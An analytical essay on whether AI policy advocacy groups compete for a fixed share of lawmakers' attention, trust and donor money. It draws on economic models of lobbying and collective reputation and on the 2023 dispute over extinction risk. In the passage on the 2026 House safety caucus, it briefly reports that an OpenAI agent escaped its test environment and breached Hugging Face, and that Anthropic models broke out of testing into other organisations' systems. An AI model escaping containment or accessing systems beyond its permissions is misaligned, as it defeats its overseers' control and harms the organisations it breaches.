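# Whether influence over AI policy is zero-sum among advocacy organisations

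## The groups, the people they try to reach, and what they might compete for

In AI policy, an advocacy group is a non-profit or campaign organisation that tries to change what governments do about artificial intelligence. Dozens of these groups now press for stronger rules. They approach many of the same lawmakers, talk to the same reporters and apply to the same donors, so the people who run and fund them have reason to ask whether one group's visibility hurts the others.

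A group that fears AI systems may escape human control and a group that wants to protect children from harmful chatbots might ask the same congressional office for a meeting in the same week. The aide who covers technology has only one free half-hour. If the child-safety group gets it, the loss-of-control group has to wait, perhaps until after the vote it cared about. But the aide may find time for both, and may decide that AI deserves more of her time. If she finds out that either group exaggerated, she may be less receptive to the other, or may think better of it by contrast. Afterwards, both groups will tell their donors about the meeting. A donor who supports both could shift money towards whichever seems to have more influence, or could decide that the whole cause deserves more.

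### What a group can gain or lose

The free half-hour is zero-sum because the groups are dividing a fixed total, so one group's gain equals the others' combined loss. The aide's time over the month is a rival resource, which means that when one group uses some of it, less is left for the others. But the total available for AI can grow, because she can take hours from farm policy.

Attention is the time and thought that lawmakers, their staff or the public give to an issue or a group. Trust is outsiders' readiness to believe what a group tells them. Sometimes outsiders trust a set of groups as a whole, and those groups then share a reputation that any one of them can affect by its conduct. Funder goodwill is donors' willingness to support a group or the field as a whole. These three need not behave alike, because an aide can believe one group without believing the next any less, whereas an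 hour or a dollar can go to only one group or issue.

A group can lose attention even when the total grows. Suppose the office gives the two groups four hours a month, two hours each. A year later it gives them six, but the child-safety group gets four and a half. Total attention has risen by half, yet the loss-of-control group has lost a quarter of what it had. This is not zero-sum, because the child-safety group gained two and a half hours while the loss-of-control group lost half an hour. How much the loss should bother the loss-of-control group depends on how much it cares about what the child-safety group is asking for.

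Influence means a change in what policymakers decide that would not have happened without the group, so none of this counts as influence yet. In *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026), the head of CeSIA, a French AI safety think tank, sorts policymakers into four levels. Policymakers at level 0 know that serious people see a big problem. At level 1 they believe it themselves, at level 2 they push for safety, and at level 3 they do so even if they must act alone or give something up. Forty current members of Congress, about 7%, have publicly discussed loss of control or artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most tasks). The CeSIA head places those discussions at level 0 or 1 and counts roughly three members at level 3. These are rough judgements by one advocate who openly has a stake in the argument, but the gap between forty and three is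 wide enough to remain even if the counts are well off.

Attention can still lead to influence. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) held 17 interviews with policy experts about how industry shapes American AI policy. Experts named agenda-setting (shaping which questions policymakers take up) in 15 of the interviews and advocacy (direct persuasion) in 13.

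The hard part of the definition is "would not have happened without the group". In November 2026, 26 members of the House of Representatives, seven of them Republicans, announced an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, an informal alliance of legislators. Any group that had briefed one of them could plausibly claim some credit. But *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026) quotes a press release that cited security incidents. In July, an OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and breached the AI company Hugging Face, and Anthropic had then disclosed that its own models had broken out of testing and into other organisations' systems. Years of briefings may have prepared those members to see the incidents as a reason to act, but we can't tell from the announcement alone.

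### The field in late 2026

Think tanks such as the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology mostly publish research and brief officials, usually without campaigning for a particular bill. CeSIA is blunter and presses officials to name catastrophic risks explicitly.

Lobbying groups want specific legislation. Americans for Responsible Innovation, founded by a former congressman, is probably the most visible of them in Washington. It has 34 employees and likely spends more than $20 million a year, according to *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* (2026), a contractor's record of several weeks spent trying to list every organisation in the field. Encode AI and the Alliance for Secure AI do similar work. All three signed a September 2026 letter to the Senate's party leaders (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026), which is a good guide to what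 this part of the field wants. The twenty signatory organisations asked that government, not the companies, set binding safety standards for advanced AI, that independent audits of models be mandatory, and that Congress leave states free to go further than federal law.

The influence of membership and protest campaigns depends on how many people support them. Common Cause, a democracy-reform group, and Demand Progress Action, a progressive campaign organisation, both signed the September letter. PauseAI, which organises protests and meetings with politicians, asks for much more. It wants a halt to the development of the most advanced systems.

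Other organisations start from harms that people already suffer. Common Sense Media works on children's use of technology, and Consumer Reports works on product safety. The Human Line Project collects accounts of people who lost touch with reality during long exchanges with chatbots. Public Citizen, a consumer group, asks Congress to set enforceable rules for each sector, protect workers and children, and refuse to bail out AI investors.

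Super PACs are political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. Two of them oppose each other over AI. Public First Action supports candidates who favour regulation. Anthropic has given it $40 million, as Earle (2026) reported in the New York Post story *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*. Leading the Future, which has links to OpenAI, wants a single national framework instead of differing state laws. It campaigned against Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman whom Public First Action's money had supported.

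These kinds of organisation overlap. Public Citizen lobbies, publishes research and mobilises supporters. Leicht's *the flood* describes Americans for Responsible Innovation as connected to the Public First network, so a lobbying group and a super PAC may be parts of one operation. The socially conservative Institute for Family Studies and the progressive Demand Progress Action both signed the September letter, and Bores signed it as an individual.

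The usual estimate of the field's size is about 45 organisations and 500 people outside technical research. The head of CeSIA uses this figure, which comes from *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025). McAleese estimated staff numbers from team pages, LinkedIn and published work. A revised count gives 49 organisations and growth of roughly 30% a year.

The figure includes many people who don't work in advocacy and leaves out some who do. McAleese's itemised list comes to 489 full-time posts, but 85 of those are in government bodies such as the European AI Office and another 20 are at OpenAI and DeepMind. The list labels only nine organisations, with 79 posts between them, as "advocacy". But it omits Americans for Responsible Innovation, whose staff would add more than 40% to those 79 posts, and it has no consumer or child-safety groups. A fair guess is that somewhat more than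 a hundred people worldwide worked full-time on AI safety advocacy in 2025, which fits the CeSIA head's remark that about a fifth of the 500 "are knocking on doors". The number is surely higher now, since *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* describes a "flood" of new funding in 2026.

Industry lobbies on a much larger scale. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026) used federal disclosures to count 3,570 lobbyists who worked on AI, data centres or autonomous vehicles in 2025, or 26% of all federal lobbyists. Because many lobbyists serve several clients, the report also counts each pairing of a lobbyist with a client. Companies and their trade groups accounted for 5,016 of the 6,110 pairings, or 82%, and non-corporate clients, including unions and universities, accounted for the other 1,094. The US Chamber of Commerce alone hired 91 lobbyists. Most of the lobbyists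 also work on other subjects, so these counts overstate the effort that goes into AI. Lobbying has grown so quickly that non-corporate clients had about two-thirds as many pairings in 2025 as all clients together had in 2022.

Lobbying income follows the same pattern, though the published totals are inconsistent. Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026) put Washington lobbyists' income from AI work at almost $130 million for 2025. Oprysko (2026), in *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech*, reported more than $53 million for the first quarter of 2026, up 36% on a year earlier. That rise implies about $39 million in early 2025, which is more than the $37.2 million that Bloomberg Government gave as a record for the end of that year, so the two analyses cannot be measuring the same thing.

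OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together reported spending about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). Meta spent $5.9 million in the same quarter on lobbying about all subjects, not just AI, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). The companies don't all want the same policies, since some favour more oversight.

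The head of CeSIA cites a count by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that tracks lobbying, of the meetings that senior European Commission officials held on AI in 2023. Industry had 84 of the 97 meetings, civil society had 12 and academics had one.

For another comparison, the United Nations climate convention had admitted 3,907 non-governmental organisations as observers by 2025, more than eighty times the 45 on McAleese's list. This somewhat overstates the size of climate advocacy, because trade associations and universities can also be observers. It also overstates AI safety's presence at the United Nations, where fewer than five of its core organisations work regularly, by the CeSIA head's estimate.

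### How a congressional office hears from outsiders

Most approaches to Congress begin with junior staff. Interns and staff assistants answer the telephone and log what constituents want. Legislative assistants take most of the meetings with outside groups, and each covers several subjects, which may include technology alongside banking or veterans' affairs. A member of the House can employ at most 18 permanent staff, some of whom work in the home district, so an office seldom has anyone who works only on AI. Assistants tend to want something they can use, such as a one-page summary or draft wording for a bill, but many groups describe a problem without offering either.

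If an assistant thinks the idea is worth pursuing, it goes up to the legislative director, who manages the member's whole programme, and then perhaps to the chief of staff, who weighs the politics and guards the member's time. Some outsiders, usually those with an old working relationship with the office or many voters in the district, start at that level.

A persuaded member can introduce a bill, but most bills never leave committee. Federal lawmakers have introduced at least 99 AI bills in the current Congress, according to a tally POGO cites. Committees hold the hearings and rewrite the text, and their specialist staff often know the subject better than anyone in a member's own office. Party leaders then largely decide which bills reach a vote, which helps explain why the September signatories wrote to John Thune and Chuck Schumer, the Senate's majority and minority leaders.

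How much groups compete probably depends on the seniority of the people they try to reach. A legislative assistant can meet several groups in a week, but leaders negotiating a single federal framework can accommodate far fewer requests. In those negotiations, a group that wants audits may compete with one that wants protections for children, even if both could easily meet the same assistant.

### Working inside and pressing from outside

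Inside advocacy works through an institution's own channels, such as private briefings, replies to consultations and help with drafting. Outside advocacy uses protests, advertising or threats at election time to put pressure on policymakers who ignore an issue. In their study of companies, Wei and colleagues make a related distinction between channels that act on policymakers directly and those that run through academics, the media or the public.

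In October 2026, the progressive group Guardrails Action applied outside pressure by warning politicians in a letter that they would meet "active, mobilized opposition" if they did not commit to safety regulation (Gold, *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates*, 2026). A group that depends on invitations would find it hard to send such a letter.

The need for invitations can also make groups less explicit about risks. The head of CeSIA describes a joint submission that around ten civil-society organisations prepared for an international consultation. Most of them had already signed a public call for "red lines", limits that AI must never cross, yet their text named no specific risk. They hoped it would gain them access, and feared that officials who disagreed about a named risk would dismiss the rest. CeSIA hesitated for two weeks, argued for naming the risks, and finally filed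 its own submission. Its head calls the others' choice a defensible bet, and concedes that international institutions give pure advocacy organisations only limited access. The head proposes a division of labour, in which some groups keep their access and others speak bluntly.

Many campaigns mix the two methods. Samuel Buteau, the one person working on the Canadian Parliament for the campaign group ControlAI, brought together members from several parties who publicly signed a statement on the risks of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). The CeSIA head says this led to a series of parliamentary hearings. The CeSIA head counts ControlAI's plan as the outsider's game, although in Canada it depended on winning over individual legislators.

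There are three main views of how these groups affect one another. The first is that they compete for a fixed amount of attention, so whatever one group wins, the others lose. The second is that they share a reputation, so one group's conduct can damage the trust the others depend on. The third, which the head of CeSIA holds, is that policymakers take a problem seriously only after they have heard about it repeatedly from independent people, so each new voice increases the attention available to all.

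## The view that groups compete for a fixed amount of attention

A college student who had talked to congressional staff stated this view most plainly, in a 2025 piece for people considering careers in AI policy. The student argued that policy can be positive-sum but a policymaker's attention is zero-sum. The student admitted to not being an expert, so the claim's credibility depends on the reasoning behind it.

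That reasoning starts from the premise that legislators' offices are overstretched. Constituents call about potholes, conspiracy theories and rent they can't pay, and dozens of interest groups want something too. Staff can't study every claim, so they take up a problem only when they are sure it is real. A good argument is seldom enough to convince them, because they also want to hear it from someone they already trust. They then check with allies and backers whether the member would lose support by taking up the problem. Few ideas get through this process. The student therefore compares advocacy groups to species competing for a niche with limited resources, and advises them to take as much of a legislator's attention as they can when some becomes available.

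Other sources support parts of this account. In Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap*, Kevin Kosar, who studies Congress, points out that legislators and their staff are seldom at the leading edge of science, yet they write the laws with less help from civil servants than a parliament gets. *Lobbying Influence and Agenda Setting in Congress* (2013) also centres on the reliance on trusted messengers. Demand for legislators' time is growing too. In Bloomberg Government's *K Street Shifts AI Lobbying to Where the Power Is Going—Congress* (2026), lobbyists said they were turning from the White House to Capitol Hill.

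Species compete hardest with those that live most like them. The student doesn't say so, but the niche comparison implies that the same is true of advocacy groups. A group that wants independent audits of AI models would then compete more with another group that wants audits than with the farm lobby, because both audit groups need the same aides, hearings and donors.

But some of the student's other advice fits poorly with the idea that attention is fixed. The student urges people who worry about extinction to also work on deepfakes and online safety, because lawmakers already care about those subjects and will come to trust whoever helps. Attention to one AI problem would then lead to attention for another. Even in the student's main example, the Senate's 2025 vote against a moratorium on state AI laws, child-safety groups and AI policy lawyers helped each other.

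### A model of limited attention

*Informational lobbying and agenda distortion* (Cotton and Dellis, 2015) presents an economic model in which groups compete to influence a policymaker who faces two issues but has the time and budget to reform only one.

Each issue has one interest group, which wants its reform whether or not the public would benefit. The policymaker wants only beneficial reforms but doesn't know which ones they are. Both groups decide at the same time whether to find out, at a cost of *c* each, if their own reform is beneficial. If a group does so, the policymaker sees the answer, good or bad. Groups can't lie, hide evidence or give money. The policymaker can then investigate either issue herself, at a cost of *d* each time, before she chooses.

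In the paper's worked example, the right decision is worth 3 to the public on the major issue and 1 on the minor issue. Each reform has a 40% chance of being beneficial, *c* is 1/3 and *d* is 1.

Suppose there are no groups. If the policymaker investigates nothing, she leaves both issues alone, which is right 60% of the time and gives her 0.6 × 3 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.4. If she investigates the major issue, she is sure to get it right, which gives her 3 + 0.6 − 1 = 2.6. So she investigates only the major issue.

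Once the groups can lobby, the minor group pays for evidence because it has no chance otherwise. If the evidence is good, the policymaker adopts the proven reform at once, because doing so gives her 1 + 0.6 × 3 = 2.8, while investigating the major issue first would give her only 2.6. If the evidence is bad, she investigates the major issue as before. The major group could also bring evidence to keep its issue first, but it does better to save its money and hope that the minor group fails.

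| | Without groups | With groups |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the major reform passes | 40% | 24% |
| Chance that the minor reform passes | 0% | 40% |
| Chance that either reform passes | 40% | 64% |
| Expected benefit to the public | 3.60 | 3.52 |

Cotton and Dellis were mainly interested in the bottom row, which shows that honest evidence made policy worse by drawing the policymaker away from the more important issue. The other rows, which are at least as interesting for advocacy groups, show that the major group lost 16 percentage points although nobody argued against it. But the minor group gained 40, so the contest was not zero-sum even with a single slot, because the slot would usually have gone unused without lobbying. If a reform is worth 1 to the group that wants it, the minor group's gain after paying for evidence is about 0.07, against the major group's loss of 0.16, so together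 they would have done better if neither had lobbied.

This outcome depends on the numbers. Let π be the chance that each reform is beneficial, and α the importance of the major issue relative to the minor one. Cotton and Dellis proved that when the two reforms are equally promising, lobbying makes policy worse if and only if four conditions hold:

- π < 1/2
- π(α − 1) < *d* ≤ πα
- π² < *c* ≤ π
- α > 1/π

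Lobbying can make policy worse only if both reforms are more likely bad than good, evidence is neither very easy nor very hard to produce, and one issue matters much more than the other. If the policymaker could adopt both reforms, lobbying would never make policy worse. The harm also disappears if the minor group has to go first, because the major group can then respond with evidence of its own. A group is therefore safer if it keeps track of what others are bringing to a policymaker's office.

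Groups in this model may lobby a policymaker to change her mind or just to move their issue up her agenda. They therefore have a reason to lobby people who already agree with them, because a senator who favours AI regulation still has to choose which AI bill to work on.

Scarce attention does not always lead to worse policy. *Competing for Attention* (Cotton 2015) models a policymaker who reviews only the proposals whose backers make the largest political contributions. Groups with better proposals pay more, so she can judge even the proposals she never reads by what their backers paid, and she adopts the best ones. The groups compete for a fixed number of reviews, but the policy outcome is not zero-sum. Dellis and Oak (2019), in *Informational Lobbying and Pareto-Improving Agenda Constraint*, found that limiting the number of reforms a policymaker can adopt sometimes leaves every group better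 off on average. The limit discourages lobbying by groups with weak cases, which would otherwise hope that a policymaker who can check only some of the evidence would take their effort as a sign of merit.

Cotton and Dellis give each reform only one supporter, so their model has to be extended to cover allied groups. Suppose two groups wanted the same reform. Once either had revealed the truth about it, a report from the other would add nothing, and each would prefer that the other produce the report. Allies might duplicate work or wait for each other, but only groups with different requests would compete for slots.

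### The complaint of 2023

In 2023 a similar argument divided people who wanted governments to regulate AI. An open letter in March called for a pause in AI development, and in May the Center for AI Safety, a research group, published a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. People who worked on bias, privacy and labour objected that such warnings drew attention away from harms AI was already causing.

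Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), of the Oxford Internet Institute, complained in May that experts had warned of these present harms for years, and urged people to focus on them instead of science fiction. In June the editors of Nature gave two reasons for the complaint. They argued that talk of all-powerful machines encourages countries to race each other, which helps technology companies and weakens the case for regulating them, and that it lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation. Both reasons could hold even if the public spent twice as long thinking about AI, so neither depends on attention being fixed.

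In July, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues made the argument from scarcity in *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, explaining how displacement might work. Governments pass a limited number of laws each year, and funders have to choose priorities. People also take cues from each other about what matters, so attention gathers on a few subjects. A rule designed for one danger may also not suit another. For example, limits on the open release of AI models might help to prevent a rogue AI but could make it harder to promote transparency or prevent monopolies. Richards and colleagues conceded that alarm about rogue AI draws policymakers towards AI safety in general, but worried that the alarm might backfire.

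That autumn, the British government planned to invite only 100 people to its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and its representative blamed the small venue, according to the news site Verdict. More than 100 civil society organisations signed a letter of protest, published in Connected by Data's *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (2023), objecting that the summit focused too much on speculative risks and had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI. There were more signatories than seats, so most of them could not have attended whatever the agenda. They also objected that technology companies dominated the event, so one set of advocates was not simply pushing out another.

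In Washington, critics pointed to money. *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, a POLITICO report from late 2023, said that Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on catastrophic risks, funded the salaries of staff in all three Senate offices that Schumer had asked to look into AI. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, said that very few groups were asking him to regulate biased facial recognition. His remark is evidence of an imbalance in who was lobbying him, but we can't tell from it whether he would have heard more about facial recognition if the other groups had stayed away.

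Defenders of the AI safety groups answered that the two causes could share remedies. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, a TIME article, Brauner and Chan (2023) proposed independent audits of AI companies. They wrote that audits had already uncovered bias in facial recognition and could one day catch systems that subvert human control. Price and Connelly (2023), in *Nature and the Machines*, replied that critics such as Nature's editors wanted to push aside a question that deserved discussion. Others observed that newspapers don't reserve a single slot for stories about the police, so a report on police corruption can lead to more coverage of police incompetence, at the expense of some unrelated subject.

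Not all the defenders rejected the idea of a fixed total of attention. Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, told POLITICO that Washington could work on present and future risks together, but in the same conversation he called questions about racial bias in facial recognition a "major distraction" from regulating AI. People on both sides assumed that attention was scarce whenever the other side was getting it. They offered little evidence for this in 2023, and survey experiments on the question came later.

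### Whether allies compete too

Even if the critics of 2023 were right that issues compete for attention, groups working on the same issue may not. An aide might spend an hour on extinction instead of biased hiring software, but a second group warning about extinction wouldn't necessarily take time from the first. It might persuade her to spend another hour on the issue.

The total attention available may also grow because groups do some of the work themselves. Hall and Deardorff (2006) describe lobbying as a subsidy to legislators who already agree with the lobbyist. The lobbyist supplies information, political intelligence and labour, which let the legislator do more towards the goals they share. A group that brings a sound draft of a bill may save an office more time than it takes.

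These are good objections to the idea that staff time is fixed, but they apply less well to other things that groups need. Lobbyists cannot create more seats at a hearing or more time on the Senate floor. In September 2026, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders to hold a vote on their AI bill (Solender 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). That same month, LaCasse, in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, relayed a report that Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating a separate AI safety bill. Supporters of the Hawley–Blumenthal bill therefore needed floor time from Thune, the majority leader, who was reportedly working on the other bill. An advocacy group could like both bills and still find that progress on one delayed the other.

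A single bill can include requests from more than one group. Senators can merge two texts, or put audits and protections for children in the same package. Groups with compatible requests can therefore share a place on the legislative agenda, and rivalry should be sharpest between groups that want incompatible wording or that each insist on their own bill.

### The case for speaking with one voice

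If attention is fixed, allied groups should agree on one request and let a few spokesmen make it, preferably people the office already trusts. Donors should favour larger, established groups, because a newcomer uses up scarce meetings introducing itself. Companies may already benefit from this kind of unity. Technology firms broadly want less liability, lighter regulation and lower taxes, and *Capitol Hill Climbing* (cainhillier, 2026) argues that such agreement can crowd out civil society. Meta alone had one lobbyist for every eight members of Congress in 2024. However, AI firms also fund both sides of the debate over regulation.

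The September 2026 letter that Americans for Responsible Innovation published shows how groups can agree on a request and what they give up to do so. The twenty organisations called their shared demands a minimum, and mentioned whistleblower protections and further rules on children's use of chatbots only as other measures that deserved attention. Common Sense Media signed even though children are its main concern. It presumably judged that sharing in a joint request was worth more than making a separate one, but groups with less to gain from the common list may choose differently. The Guardrails Action letter that Gold reported followed three weeks later with its own demands. A single request can still have many backers, and some of the September letter's force surely came from its twenty signatories.

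Duplication is a more practical reason to consolidate. Matsakis (2023), in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*, found several new groups with overlapping concerns. Two, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy and the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, had such similar names that she warned readers not to confuse them. A busy aide could easily confuse them too, and would probably learn more from meeting both groups together than from meeting them separately.

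Yet Matsakis also described a previously unreported new group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, which one of its founders was funding with his own money. Three years later it is probably the most visible lobbying group in the field. A donor who backed only established groups in 2023 would not have funded it.

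## The view that groups share one reputation and can damage it for each other

A newcomer such as Americans for Responsible Innovation may take up an hour that an aide would otherwise have given to an older group. It may also change how much the aide trusts the older group, which people who hold the second view think matters more. A busy aide can't keep track of dozens of AI organisations. If one of them tells her something alarming that turns out to be wrong, she may remember only that it came from "the AI safety people" and discount what the next one tells her.

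Shared trust is not zero-sum, because a careful group makes the others more believable, while a careless one can leave every group worse off, including itself. The worry is that a group can do this damage unintentionally and that the others suffer most of it.

### How a shared reputation forms and lasts

Jean Tirole's *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (1996) was a first attempt to model this problem. The paper is about corruption and the quality of firms' products, but its logic also applies to advocacy. People judge a stranger partly by what they know of her own past and partly by how others like her have behaved. A shared reputation matters when people can learn some of her past but not all of it. If they knew all of it, they would have no need to consider the others, and if they could learn none of it, she would gain nothing by behaving well. Congressional aides usually have this kind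 of partial knowledge about advocates.

In a 1993 working-paper version, Tirole assumed that some members of a group are always honest, some always cheat, and the rest cheat when it benefits them. To apply this to an aide with invented numbers, suppose that of every ten AI groups, four never exaggerate, two always do, and four do so when it benefits them. If a group has exaggerated in the past, the aide has an even chance of finding out. If she knows nothing bad about a group, she relies on it only if she is at least 75% sure that it is honest. Each year one group in ten closes and a new one replaces it.

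As long as the waverers don't exaggerate, a group with a clean record is honest 88% of the time. The aide relies on such groups, which gives the waverers a reputation to protect. If the waverers exaggerate, the figure falls to 55% and the aide stops relying on any of these groups, so the waverers have nothing to lose by exaggerating. Either situation can therefore persist.

Suppose the waverers behave until a heated fight over a bill tempts all four to exaggerate for one year. They have little reason to stop afterwards, because their past may come out whatever they do. Even if every wavering newcomer behaved well from then on, the aide could not be 75% sure of a clean-looking group until the eighth year. A group that starts just after the fight therefore faces seven years of disbelief however well it behaves. If exaggerating is worth about a third as much to it as being believed, and it discounts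 the future by 5% a year, a wavering newcomer does better to exaggerate from the start. The same is true of the next newcomer, so the aide's confidence in a clean-looking group stays near 55% long after the original offenders have closed. Tirole described such newcomers as suffering from the "original sin of their elders". A single year of good behaviour would not repair the damage, although Tirole cautioned that he had shown this only in an example and had no general proof.

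The result depends on the aide being unable to tell new groups from old ones. In practice she can look up when a group started, but she may still wonder whether the same people are behind it.

The model also helps explain why groups might protect their shared reputation less than they would all like. A group that declines to use a frightening but shaky statistic is the only one to lose the headline, while the trust it preserves also benefits every group the aide confuses with it. The incentive to be careful is weakest when the field's reputation is already poor, because honesty then brings so little benefit. A car company can deal with a similar problem by dismissing workers who do bad work, even though buyers never learn who built their cars, but nobody can dismiss an advocacy group from the field. The nearest equivalent is a large donor withdrawing the group's funding.

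### Common funders, staff and positions

Anton Leicht, a researcher who writes about AI politics, argues in *Unbundling the AI Safety Pitch* (2025) that AI safety groups are unusually hard to tell apart because of how the field grew. It began with a small circle of people who took AI seriously when few others did. Most of the early money came from Open Philanthropy and, for a time, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Recruits came mainly from major universities in English-speaking countries, often through the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. When one kind of organisation worked, people copied it elsewhere.

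Leicht sees nothing illicit in this and calls it a very successful first chapter. But it left the groups more like each other than like anyone else in AI policy. They tend to adopt the same proposals at the same time and rarely disagree in public, so a proposal that goes badly hurts them all. Leicht thinks this happened after some of them put all their effort into supporting SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that failed in 2024. The groups may disagree more in private, but policymakers can't take that into account because they don't see it.

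A group can also be hurt by the nationality or politics of others in its field, even if nobody has misbehaved. Leicht points out that Senator Ted Cruz portrayed the Centre for the Governance of AI, which began in Britain, as a foreign agent. A plainly American or Republican group would be harder to accuse of this, but only if it were separate enough from the others for people to notice the difference.

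The same problem arises inside organisations. Many relay leading scientists' views, do their own policy research, lobby officials and campaign in public, and each activity can undermine the others. Opponents can more easily dismiss a scientist as partisan if advocacy groups fund and promote her work. If protesters have just thrown paint at a policymaker, he is unlikely to invite their colleagues onto an advisory panel.

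Leicht therefore wants organisations to specialise. Some would do research without lobbying, and others would campaign without seeking invitations. One might make a security case to conservatives while another worked with unions on job losses. They would disagree openly, including over other safety groups' bills, and sometimes lose allies as a result. The disagreements would have to be real. In an earlier essay, *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This* (2025), Leicht warned that renaming AI safety "AI security" would fool nobody if the same people made the same requests.

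A group could then take a risk without endangering every other group's reputation. If it spent years warning about AI-assisted cyberattacks, policymakers would turn to it first if it was right, and it would bear most of the loss of credibility itself if it was wrong. Leicht sees a precedent in climate politics. When Extinction Rebellion, a group known for disruptive protests, angers people, organisations that present themselves mainly as climate groups suffer some of the backlash, while those with a distinct focus largely escape it.

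Leicht concedes that the drawback is a loss of unity. This became clearer in 2026, when Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte presented a draft AI bill. It would have adopted the most ambitious state rules on advanced AI as federal law and strengthened the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In exchange, it offered companies pre-emption, meaning federal law would override many state laws on the same subject. Prominent safety groups rejected the draft, and Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements against Trahan. Leicht, who liked the draft, feared that other politicians would expect the same treatment if they proposed any new idea about safety.

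If some safety groups had publicly backed Trahan, she and her colleagues would have seen that the field was divided. But the groups that opposed pre-emption would have had less bargaining power, because their alliance included unions and child-safety groups that would never have accepted the trade. Leicht accepts such "friendly fire" on the grounds that nobody yet knows which safety policy is best. A group that is confident of its policy has less reason to agree.

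Groups can act together and still remain distinct. The September 2026 letter to Senate leaders had conservative and progressive signatories, and their shared request was probably more persuasive because they were hard to confuse with one another.

### Resistance to groups that seem to want power

A group can lose trust without exaggerating anything if outsiders think it is trying to gain power. Richard Ngo (2024), in *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*, argues that the AI safety community is "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to do things that greatly increase its power, whatever its motives. He wrote the essay in a personal capacity while working at OpenAI.

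His examples include raising a lot of money, seeking influence in governments and companies, recruiting students, and favouring people who worry about AI risk for jobs and grants. Any advocacy group does some of this. Ngo thinks the AI safety community does more of it than most, partly because it reasons directly from goals to means and partly because it feels time is short. It has also concentrated on elites with similar motives.

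Outsiders can't see motives, so they watch who is gaining power and resist them. Ngo's examples of this resistance include journalism that treats AI safety as a conspiracy, criticism of billionaires' philanthropy, and the rise of a movement for faster, open-source AI development. He also describes a possible cycle in which people who believe they must ensure a good outcome try to control others, who resist. The resistance makes the outcome look less certain, so the first group tries to gain still more control.

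Ngo would put more effort into informing the public and into preventing anyone from gaining too much power over AI, because people are less likely to see such work as a bid for power. He would also care less about whether decision-makers already worry about AI and more about whether they are competent, since competent people will come to see the risks as AI improves. Above all, he wants advocates to stop thinking it is their job to ensure that things go well, and instead to make contributions that help if the rest of the world cooperates.

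Groups may also damage their shared reputation through their combined activity. A single grant or congressional fellowship may be unremarkable, but someone who looks at them all together could see a plan. No single group controls the total, so even a group that acts modestly could face the reaction.

It is harder to say how much of the resistance came from this. People who objected to limits on open-source AI may simply have wanted open-source AI. Ngo himself says that people easily overrate bad publicity and that avoiding it is often worse than the publicity itself. One later reader of his essay thought he had underestimated how hard polarisation is to avoid, arguing that American politics will polarise almost any issue that becomes prominent enough, however cooperatively its advocates behave.

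Ngo later claimed more broadly that activists often bring about the opposite of what they want. The essay *“Pessimization” is Just Ordinary Failure* objects that he compares real movements with imaginary ones that never make mistakes. Its author thinks they should be compared with whoever would have taken their place, which for the AI safety community might have been futurists who never noticed the risks. Ngo agreed that people could use his idea to demoralise anyone who tries to do something difficult. Complaints about reputation can be used in the same way, since any group that campaigns risks embarrassing others.

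### When the most optimistic group acts for everyone

Groups with good intentions can still cause this kind of damage. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider several people who all want what is best for everyone. Any one of them can take an action that affects the whole group, and each judges separately whether it would help. The action goes ahead if even one person thinks it would, so the decision falls to whoever is most optimistic.

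Suppose five groups support the same bill, and each considers an advertisement accusing a wavering senator of endangering children. The advertisement would drive the senator away, setting the cause back by 1 unit. The errors in the groups' estimates of its value are independent and follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1. Each group then has a probability *p* of about 16% of wrongly thinking that the advertisement would help. With *N* groups, the chance that at least one runs it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

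| Groups able to run the advertisement | Chance that at least one does |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 5 | 58% |
| 10 | 82% |

None of the five groups is reckless or biased, and the average of their estimates would probably be right. But the highest estimate determines the outcome, and it tends to be too high. The problem gets worse as more groups join a field, even if they are as sensible as the existing ones.

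Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position become less willing to act alone. They could first share what they know. If they still disagree, each could demand stronger evidence before acting. On the paper's assumptions about how good or bad actions tend to be, two groups should each act only if they expect a benefit of more than 0.54, and four groups only if they expect more than 1. Or they could hold a vote and abide by it. With five groups, majority rule would cut the chance of running the harmful advertisement from 58% to about 3%. Even letting one arbitrarily chosen group decide for all five would cut it to 16%.

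These figures assume that the groups make independent mistakes. AI safety groups that share funders and advisers probably make many of the same mistakes, so five of them may amount to only two or three separate judgements. Leicht's remedy of making the groups more varied would therefore increase the chance that one of them did something foolish. The others would be better off only if the damage to them shrank by more than the risk grew. Bostrom and colleagues also assume that an action is worth the same whoever takes it, whereas Leicht wants a world in which people infer little about the other groups from one group's advertisement.

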